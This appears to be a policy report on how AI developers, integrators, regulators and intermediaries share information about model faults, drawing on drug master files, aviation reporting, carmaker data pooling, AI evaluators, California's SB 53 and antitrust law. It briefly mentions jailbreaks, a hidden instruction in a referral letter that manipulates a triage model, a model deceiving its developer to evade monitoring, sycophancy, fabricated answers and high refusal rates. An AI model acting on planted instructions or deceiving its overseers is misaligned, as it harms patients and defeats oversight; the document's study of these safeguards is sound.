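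Several documents can each be accurate and still omit a fault that arises between components. Suppose C scans its older paper letters with software from another company, whose manual accurately states that the software reads 99.8% of characters correctly. In one letter, the software misreads the "U" in "6U" as a zero, so B's converter finds no abbreviation to expand and A's model reports 60. A had assumed that the text would be typed, and B took this to include scanned text. Only a test of the whole chain, from the paper letter to the proposed dose, would be likely to reveal the error.

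Safety manuals, model cards and the information under Annex XII all go from the supplier to the integrator, so A does not learn from them whether its assumptions hold in hospitals. A could attach a return form listing each assumption for B to mark as met, not met or unknown. Completing it would reveal little about B's product. If a third of A's medical customers replied that they could not ensure written-out units, A would have a strong reason to repair the model instead of adding another line to the manual.

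The form could also include a question about whether anyone outside the hospital receives the model's output. B, which plans to sell triage scores to insurers, would then have to disclose the plan, leave the question blank or give a false answer in writing.

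## Intermediaries that see confidential data and pass on findings

A's safety manual and B's return form are useful only if each company believes what the other writes. An intermediary, which receives confidential information from several organisations and passes on only findings, can check what they write. The organisations then have to trust the intermediary but not each other. They also need fewer contracts, since eleven companies exchanging data in pairs would need 55 agreements, but only eleven if each signs with the same intermediary.

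An organisation gives its data to an intermediary under written terms. The intermediary checks the data or combines it with other organisations' data, removes whatever would reveal the source, and passes on the result.

### A file that only the regulator reads

A company that makes the active ingredient of a medicine often sells it to several companies that make tablets. Before approving the tablets, the regulator wants to know how the supplier makes the ingredient, which the supplier may not want its customers to learn. In the United States, the supplier can send these details straight to the medicines regulator, the FDA, in a drug master file. FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989), a guideline still on the agency's website, describes the procedure:

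1. The supplier submits a file on the significant steps and controls in making the ingredient. The FDA checks the format and assigns a number, but does not yet review the contents.
2. The supplier signs a letter of authorization, which permits the FDA to consult the file for a named customer, and sends the customer a copy.
3. The customer includes the letter in its own application, and the FDA reviews the file.
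4. If the reviewers find a deficiency, they send the details only to the supplier. The customer learns the general subject.
5. The supplier amends the file and sends the customer a copy of the covering letter, so the customer knows that it has responded.

The supplier must also notify these customers of any pertinent change to the file. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Cross-Center Master Files* (2025), submitting a file is voluntary, and the agency neither approves nor rejects it. Because the FDA usually reviews a file only when an application refers to it, a file number is not evidence of safety.

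The scope of the letter also matters. *Letters of Authorization*, a presentation for the FDA (Johnson, 2026), gives an invented example in which a supplier adds a second factory to its file. The customer buys only from the first factory, but its letter covers the whole file, so the FDA assumes that the customer uses both. Because nobody has inspected the second factory, the FDA declines to approve the customer's medicine until the supplier narrows the letter. A letter for an AI model would similarly have to name the version that the customer uses.

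The FDA also accepts master files for medical devices. If B's triage product counts as a device in the United States, A could in principle file its test set and B could refer to it. FDA reviewers could then check A's error rates against evidence that B never sees. But the fourth step would not help B much with the dose fault, because B might learn that the FDA wanted more information about medication lists, but not that the model reads "6u" as 60.

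The FDA generally does not let a company applying to sell a biological product, such as a vaccine, rely on a master file for information about the active substance. These products depend heavily on how they are made, and the FDA expects the applicant to know and control the process. A regulator could reasonably take the same view of AI models, whose training can affect their behaviour in ways that tests miss.

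### How a carcinogen got past the regulators

In June 2018 a customer of the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai complained about an unexplained peak in a routine test of valsartan, an ingredient of blood-pressure medicines. The peak was NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Ruepp, Frötschl and colleagues explain in *The EU Response to the Presence of Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicines* (2021) that in several related ingredients such impurities formed during the last manufacturing step, often in a reaction with sodium nitrite. A master file keeps manufacturing details like these from customers.

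The supplier investigated and found that only one of its processes was affected. The FDA called this investigation inadequate in a warning letter, because the agency had also found NDMA in batches from another process. Brennan (2018) reports in *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* that the FDA had sent the company reports of quality defects in November 2016 and May 2017. The agency released those reports in August 2018, after the recalls had begun.

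Confidentiality was not the only cause. EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* reports that nobody had previously recognised these impurities as a possible problem in this class of medicines. A regulator could therefore have read the whole file without looking for them. Tablet makers with the same details might also have missed them, but more chemists would have had a chance to notice.

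The company that sells the medicine remains responsible for the risk even if it can't see the confidential file, according to *Nitrosamine contamination*, a trade article on the European rules. It has to get the information it needs from the supplier through a quality agreement. EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020) shows that industry groups disagreed about whether customers should be told more. EFPIA, which represents research-based drug companies, wanted a way to require ingredient makers that hold a European quality certificate to disclose more to their customers. AESGP, which represents makers of non-prescription medicines, feared that giving customers the same information the certifying body receives would defeat the purpose of the certification procedure.

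AESGP also complained that some ingredient makers restricted customers' audits, for example by limiting access to documents or charging each auditor £5,000. A supplier that has a file with the regulator may find it easier to refuse an audit, because it can reply that the regulator has already looked. B should therefore keep running its own tests on A's model, even if a regulator has seen the test set. In the valsartan case, a customer's test revealed the problem.

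### Pilots' reports and pooled flight data

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a clearance to approach the airport allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

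The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme in response. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to trust a scheme run by the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to act as a third party. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA reports of near misses and hazards. NASA keeps these confidential, and its analysts remove identifying details before sharing the reports. The public database leaves out the names of people and airlines but usually keeps the type of aircraft, so a reader can see which product was involved. NASA also alerts those who may be able to correct a hazard.

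In return for a report, the FAA can waive a pilot's penalty for unintentionally breaking a rule, though it may still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists further conditions, including that the pilot reports within 10 days and that the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

The system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. Experts have to read these reports. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest some years ago that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that about ten part-time specialists reviewed every report within three days. At the current volume, each member of a team that size would have to read about 1,000 reports a month. Report counts can't be used to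 measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

A second programme, ASIAS, has pooled flight-recorder data and staff reports from dozens of airlines since 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, analyses the data for the airlines and the FAA. In an early study, ASIAS combined terrain warnings from several airlines and found clusters in Northern California, whereas a single airline could easily have blamed its own few warnings on its pilots. The FAA then adjusted its procedures there.

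### Competing carmakers that pool data

In 2018 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and a group of carmakers copied the ASIAS model to create PARTS, which MITRE also runs (NHTSA, *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*). The members study driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. According to PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025), the eleven member carmakers, including Toyota, Ford and General Motors, together account for nearly 80% of US sales of cars and light commercial vehicles.

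Each carmaker gives MITRE a list of its vehicles and their features. MITRE uses vehicle identification numbers to match the lists with police crash records. The study completed in January 2025 covered 98 million vehicles and records of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. All members receive the combined results, and each carmaker also gets a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average. The government sees only the combined results.

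The researchers don't know how far each car travelled, so they estimate its exposure to traffic from how often other cars hit it from behind, which its own automatic braking should have little effect on. Suppose that for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, cars without automatic braking hit the car in front 1,000 times and cars with it do so 510 times. The estimated reduction is 1 − 510/1,000, or 49%, which is what the 2025 study found after adjusting for other differences such as drivers' ages.

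*Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, reports the first PARTS study, which used data on 47 million vehicles and could not detect any benefit from automatic braking for pedestrians. The second study, with about twice as many vehicles, found 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The larger sample probably helped, though newer vehicles may also have had better systems.

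With a university's help, a large carmaker can learn a great deal from its own vehicles, including the main braking result, without pooled data. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that General Motors and the University of Michigan studied over 700,000 crashes involving GM vehicles and found that automatic braking reduced injury crashes by 57%. According to MITRE, the PARTS figure for rear-end injury crashes in 2021–23 models was nearly 60%. But neither GM nor a smaller company such as Mazda could work out alone how its vehicles compare with its competitors' average.

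PARTS also asks for less sensitive data than the crash recordings in Sandhaus and colleagues' study, which carmakers feared would reveal how their systems work. It uses police crash records and data on which features each car has, which a buyer can find out. The success of PARTS is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would give an intermediary their test sets or records of failed training runs. PARTS members are exploring the use of data from the vehicles' own sensors, which would be a harder test of their willingness to share.

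### Evaluators who test AI models under confidentiality terms

METR, a US non-profit that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. It added that this was not the case for its other reports. Readers therefore know that the review took place, but not whether it changed anything important.

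In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. METR could read passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. An intermediary with this access can tell readers whether the missing passages would change the conclusion, without revealing what they contain.

A company has good reasons to check a draft, since an evaluator may get a fact wrong or fail to recognise a trade secret. An agreement could give the company, for example, ten working days to correct errors and mark secrets, and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. It could also let the evaluator disclose that it tested the model and note where it removed something at the company's request. If the company can withhold the whole report, it may allow publication only when the results are good, and readers will not know about the other tests.

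The British and American governments also have institutes that test models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical bodies without regulatory powers. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States now calls its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The governments have not published the full agreements, so outsiders have to infer the terms from what the institutes publish.

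Published findings have not always named the models tested. In May 2024 the British institute published tests of five models that it identified only by colours. It found all five highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A hospital could conclude that it should not rely on such safeguards, but it could not tell whether its own supplier had done better than the others. Later that year, the two institutes published joint reports that named the models they had tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

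The institutes also report findings privately to developers. In 2025 the US institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI could act so quickly because the institute gave it the technical details, which a public summary would have left out until the flaws were fixed.

### What government institutes can tell each other

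Most countries have no leading AI developer and depend on others for information from inside such companies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to pass to their counterparts. If information would be useful to share, they ask whether it is proprietary and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones. The answers put it into one of three groups:

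| What the institutes should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluating models, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, test results after a model's release |
| Withhold from the network | Test results before release, model weights, private companies' reports of cyber incidents |

They could still share some of the third group with a trusted ally. Thurnherr's main concern about companies is that they may stop cooperating if an institute shares their secrets too freely, because the institute can't force them to hand over information. Sharing detailed test methods is also risky, since an attacker could use them to get dangerous answers from a model.

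For the dose fault, the British institute would have to think carefully before telling Canada that A's model failed. It could more easily share a standard requiring medical models to pass a test of abbreviated doses. Canada could write its own test from the standard and try it on A's and D's models without seeing A's test set. But Canada would not know that A's model had already failed, so it might give the test a low priority.

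### Incident reports under California's SB 53

The intermediaries in PARTS and the evaluators depend on companies choosing to take part. By contrast, California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also report incidents.

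The law covers four kinds of incident:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from someone altering or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

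From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, combined summary of the reports each year. The summary must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. The office may also send individual reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. SB 53 separately protects some employees who report dangers.

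This system would not help with the dose fault. If a patient received 60 units of insulin because A's model misread "6u", the accident would be serious but probably not a critical safety incident. B might have to tell a medical-device regulator under other rules. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California's governor before the law passed, recommended that a reporting system's threshold match its purpose. California's threshold is reasonable for catastrophes, but it excludes the small, repeated errors that one hospital could warn another about.

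### Who pays and what each body may say

| Intermediary | Who pays | Can it demand the data? | What it may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for master files | Taxpayers and industry fees | No, but it can refuse to approve the customer's medicine | Details to the supplier, the general subject to the customer |
| NASA, for ASRS | NASA and the FAA | No | Reports without names |
| MITRE, for PARTS | US Department of Transportation | No | Averages to all members, a private comparison to each carmaker |
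| METR | Donors, while developers provide free access | No | Whatever each agreement allows |
| UK and US institutes | Taxpayers | No | Public reports, and details to the developer |
| California's emergency office | Taxpayers | Yes, for defined incidents | An anonymised annual summary, and reports to other authorities |

A publicly funded intermediary can still depend on the companies it works with. The US government pays for PARTS in full, but PARTS makes decisions by consensus, so a carmaker whose lane-keeping system performs poorly could block a study of that system. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that the government institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. METR has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs them to provide access. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has reason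 to avoid annoying them, even if nobody asks it to soften a report.

Anonymity is harder to preserve when there are few companies. PARTS requires data from at least three carmakers for each result, which meant leaving some models out of its first study. With only two, either could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. Three may not be enough if one of them is much larger. Suppose A, D and a small company E provide 60%, 35% and 5% of the doses in a pooled study. The study reports an average error rate of 1.5%, and D knows that its own rate is 0.8%. If A's rate is a and E's is e, both in per cent, then

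0.60a + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.05e = 1.5.

If D assumes that E's rate is between 0 and 4%, it can work out that A's is between 1.7 and about 2.03%. The intermediary could prevent this by publishing a range or withholding results that one company dominates, but then everyone would learn less. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, so California may have the same problem with its summaries. If a reported incident has already been in the news, removing the company's name will protect very little. Cryptographic methods can keep the raw data from the intermediary, but D could still use the published result to estimate A's rate.

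Information held by a government may also become public through a records request. Under the US regulation in FindLaw's *Drug master files*, the FDA's general disclosure rules, which protect trade secrets, determine what the public or an authorised customer can obtain from a master file. PARTS reduces the risk by keeping each carmaker's data with MITRE, so the regulator holds only combined results. ASRS removes names from the reports. These precautions protect the companies but also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the intermediary is doing its job.

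A finding can also be too general to act on. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the one in front. Cars with automatic braking made up a larger share of the crashes on curves and wintry roads than expected. The systems may work less well there, but the study could not determine whether they were switched on, and it did not account for improvements between model years. It also does not identify the carmakers whose systems need work. Sensor suppliers, which might be able to fix the problem, cannot yet join PARTS, so they get only the public report.

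Private comparisons partly solve this. An intermediary with data from A and D could publish the general finding that medical models have trouble with abbreviated doses, and send each company the list of abbreviations that its own model misreads. B would still need A's permission to see A's list, but it would know from the published finding what to ask for.

### Whether aviation's success transfers to AI

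The approach has spread beyond aviation. PARTS has produced useful results about cars, and NASA has run a confidential reporting system for railways. Some conditions in AI also favour the approach. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, which suggests that a warning about one model could help users of many others, much as United's warning could have helped TWA.

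But an AI engineer has less to gain from reporting than a pilot does. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty, whereas A's engineer has no licence to lose and is more worried about being fired or sued by A. A government body can't remove that worry by promising not to fine the engineer. Airlines also have less to hide from each other than AI companies do, since many fly the same aircraft into the same airports. An AI company's failures may reveal how it trains its models.

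A scheme for the people who use AI products would be closer to ASRS. Nurses at C and many other hospitals could report wrong doses to a body that removed the names of patients, nurses and hospitals but kept the name and version of the model. A might object to being named, although aircraft makers have to accept it. The hospitals would have to promise not to punish nurses who report their own mistakes.

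The nurses would also have to know that there was something to report. Pilots usually notice when they have nearly crashed, but C's nurses took a few seconds to correct a dose and went back to their patients. B could send the corrections to the reporting body automatically, after removing patients' details.

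## Sharing agreements between competing AI developers

A reporting scheme for hospitals would detect the dose fault only after a model had misread real prescriptions. A's engineers already know about it and could warn D before D's model harms anyone. The largest AI developers have agreed to warn each other about some dangers, but a misread dose is probably not one of them.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

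Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced AI models, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety and security information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections. The Forum had also tried a simpler method, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found.

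The agreement covers three categories of information, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives examples of each.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Possible example from the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | A hidden instruction in a referral letter moves the patient up the queue |
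| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods, technical traces they leave | Someone tries to steal the weights of A's model |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, acting autonomously | None |

A's lawyers would probably tell the engineer that the dose fault, a misread abbreviation, falls outside the agreement. The first category extends to weaknesses that compromise a model's intended functionality, which could literally include the fault, but the examples are all attacks, and the Forum describes the agreement as deliberately narrow and aimed at the most serious risks. The hidden instruction fits the category better, since somebody wrote it to manipulate the model. But B found it and is not a member, so B would have to tell A under their supply contract before A could tell D.

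Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include testing their models, strengthening their safeguards, preparing for incidents, repairing weaknesses in their own systems, and generating synthetic training data to close known safety gaps. The old agreement between A and B permitted a much narrower range of uses.

It is hard to check whether a member has kept to these purposes. If A shares 1,000 jailbreaks and D trains its model to resist them, the training changes the same model that D sells, and may also make it better at following ordinary instructions. A could not tell from the finished model whether D had used the jailbreaks for anything else, much as xAI would have struggled to show what OpenAI had done with xAI's secrets.

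The Frontier Model Forum reported its first results in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026. Members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not identify any.

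The Forum has not published the agreement's text or disclosed how many warnings the members have exchanged, how quickly they send them, or what happens to a member that misuses or withholds one. It says "legal and technical infrastructure" keeps the exchange confidential, without explaining how. There are good reasons to keep the jailbreaks secret, but publishing the number of warnings would not help an attacker. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the six companies exchange warnings every week or only a few times a year. The carmakers that pool crash data, by contrast, publish results that other researchers can examine.

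### How companies kept an earlier promise to share

In the month the Forum began, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share information about managing AI risks with each other, governments, civil society and academics, including information on attempts to get round safeguards. Nine more companies later made the same commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They broke the eight commitments into a detailed list of actions and gave credit for those that the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them got zero.

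This method is poorly suited to assessing the promise to share. A company can show publicly that it belongs to the Forum, but a warning it sends privately to a competitor leaves no public evidence to score. A low score could therefore mean that a company shares nothing or that it shares privately. The dates are easier to interpret. The Forum's founders made the promise in July 2023 and took 20 months to sign an agreement, which covers only part of what they had promised.

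### Evidence of model copying

The members seem to have found it easier to cooperate against outsiders who copy their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing one's answers to get similar abilities at a lower cost. Early in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed evidence of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In April, Bloomberg reported that the three were sharing information through the Forum to detect it.

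Competing developers have several reasons to share evidence that outsiders are copying their models. Each company sees only part of the copying, which may involve many accounts and more than one provider. Useful evidence includes suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from and patterns in their requests. Because this evidence describes what an outsider did, a company can share it without admitting a fault in its own model or revealing how it trains that model. A successful copy also takes customers from all the developers.

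Copying is also a safety concern, because the original model's safeguards may not carry over to the copy. But A would have much more reason to keep quiet about the dose fault, since warning D would mean admitting a weakness and helping D sell to the same hospitals. The exchange on copying shows that rivals can set up a working channel within months when it protects their revenue, but it is weak evidence that they would use the channel to warn each other about faults.

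Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, later testified that antitrust law required members to be careful even when discussing how to identify distillation. They could tell each other about a suspicious account, but according to Just Security, he added that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on the same day in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies accessed the models through the same API that customers use, but each relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so that they would not interfere with the tests.

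Anthropic looked mainly for harmful behaviour in long simulated tasks. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including those about drugs and biological weapons. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users when they should not have.

The Claude models did well in OpenAI's test of whether they followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more of the questions but made up a larger share of their answers. How the models rank on this test depends on what the customer needs, and a hospital might prefer a model that declines.

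The companies tested only models that were already on the market. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. The tests could still reveal problems that each company's own methods missed, but they came too late to influence the release of the models tested.

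Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the exercise despite their commercial rivalry. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because it believed OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would continue to allow access for safety evaluations.

A and D could copy this arrangement. A could run its test set on D's model and send D a list of the abbreviations that the model misreads. D would learn about the fault without seeing how A had sorted the tests. But D's servers would receive every test item, so A would need D to promise to delete them and not train on them. A could also withhold its most revealing items and write some new ones for this run.

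### Why the law distrusts conversations between rivals

Sharing even a release date can reduce competition between companies that have no written agreement to compete less. Suppose A and D are both hurrying to sell hospitals a corrected model. If A tells D that its version won't be ready before June, D can move engineers to other work and keep its price high until then. Hospitals would pay more and wait longer.

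In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons.

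Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason unless it is part of a price-fixing or similar agreement. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court recognised that even exchanging prices does not always harm competition and can sometimes help it. The judgment depends on how sensitive, recent and specific the information is, and on how many companies are in the market. AI developers have to be careful about the last factor because few of them are at the frontier.

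A conversation between A and D could easily move from a safe subject to a dangerous one. The ratings in this table are rough and assume the companies have no exemption.

| What A and D might discuss | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some models read "u" after a number as a zero | Low | Each remains free to decide what to do |
| Error rates for each abbreviation | Low to moderate | They help engineers, but also reveal the quality of a rival's product |
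| When each will release a repair | Moderate to high | Each could stop hurrying |
| What hospitals will pay for the corrected model | Very high | It could help them fix prices |
| A joint promise not to sell to hospitals until both have a repair | Very high | It limits supply, and a court may refuse to hear the safety reasons |

The warning and the joint promise both concern patients' safety, but they affect competition differently. After the warning, D can still repair its model before A does and advertise that it was first, an option the promise removes. A careful notice would therefore describe the fault but not what A plans to do about it or when.

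### Agreeing to slow down

Some researchers and companies think warnings will not be enough. A developer that fears being overtaken may release a model it would prefer to test for longer. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to address this. Under it, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on that model and notify the other developers, which would pause their work on similar models until the problem was under control.

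According to Felstead, the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing. If each decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each company signs a contract only with an auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

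A good safety reason might not protect the companies even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise. Felstead accepts that a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more generously. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of losing, since successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

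On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. He wanted the government to mediate or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman wrote that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, repeated that view. He said OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and compared the talks to airlines helping each other on safety, according to Claims Journal.

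Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in Buist v. Anthropic. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, and they argue that their subscriptions would be less valuable if the companies agreed to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption.

Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's reply. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amount to an agreement, which is far from obvious when several executives have simply praised the same essay. The case had only just begun in September and concerns a slowdown, so it offers little guidance on whether sharing a jailbreak is legal. It could still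 make lawyers more nervous about any meeting between the same companies.

### What the proposed exemption would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in July. The bill would create two exemptions from antitrust law. One would let companies exchange information or help each other with certain AI security risks. The other would let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

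The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- a hostile country, or an organisation it controls, stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
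- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- weaknesses that let unauthorised people gain access, if this creates such a risk or benefits a hostile country

Companies would have to act in good faith and almost entirely for security, and if sued, they would have to prove that they had. A company receiving information would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The exemption for exchanging information would not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs.

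Before agreeing to a delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, describing the risk and the restriction, but the bill does not require them to wait for approval. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an otherwise exempt action by showing that the action was likely to increase the overall risk. The notices would stay secret, so a customer might never learn that its supplier had agreed with competitors to delay a product.

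The dose fault is not on the list, so the bill would not change A and D's legal position. The bill also changes only antitrust law, so if A had learned about an attack from B in confidence, A would still need B's permission to tell D.

The legislation tracker PolicySoup lists the Senate bill as referred to the Judiciary Committee (*S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). The bill's sponsors also tried to put the antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Claims Journal, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported on September 15 that the Senate bill had become part of the defence legislation. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" the exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Her wording suggests that the exemption may not have stayed in, and it is unclear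 whether any final version will contain it.

Political support is uncertain. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means keeping competitors out, a reasonable concern if the largest companies can decide together when a technology is safe enough to sell.

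### The cybersecurity law that the bill copies

The bill's sponsors had a precedent in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had been reluctant to tell competitors about attacks on their computers because their lawyers warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law, said it should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing. Some uncertainty remained, and Congress passed the Act in December 2015.

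The Act lets companies share signs of a cyber threat and ways to defend against it, with each other and with the government. Its protections work together:

- Sharing such information, or helping another company with it, for a cybersecurity purpose does not violate antitrust law.
- Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing that follows the Act's rules.
- Sending information to the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request.
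- Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

The Act leaves existing contracts in force, so a company that has promised confidentiality to a supplier must still keep that promise. The Act also concerns attacks on computer systems, so it would probably cover an attempt to steal A's weights through A's network, but it would not cover a model that misreads doses or helps to design a weapon.

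Just Security argues that the Act probably changed little about what antitrust law permitted but made the rules far clearer. If so, its main effect was to help lawyers approve sharing faster. An engineer with news of an attack could get permission within an afternoon to call a competitor, because the lawyer could cite the statute.

This clarity depends on the Act remaining in force. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods and let it lapse several times. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries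 want the protections to last until 2035.

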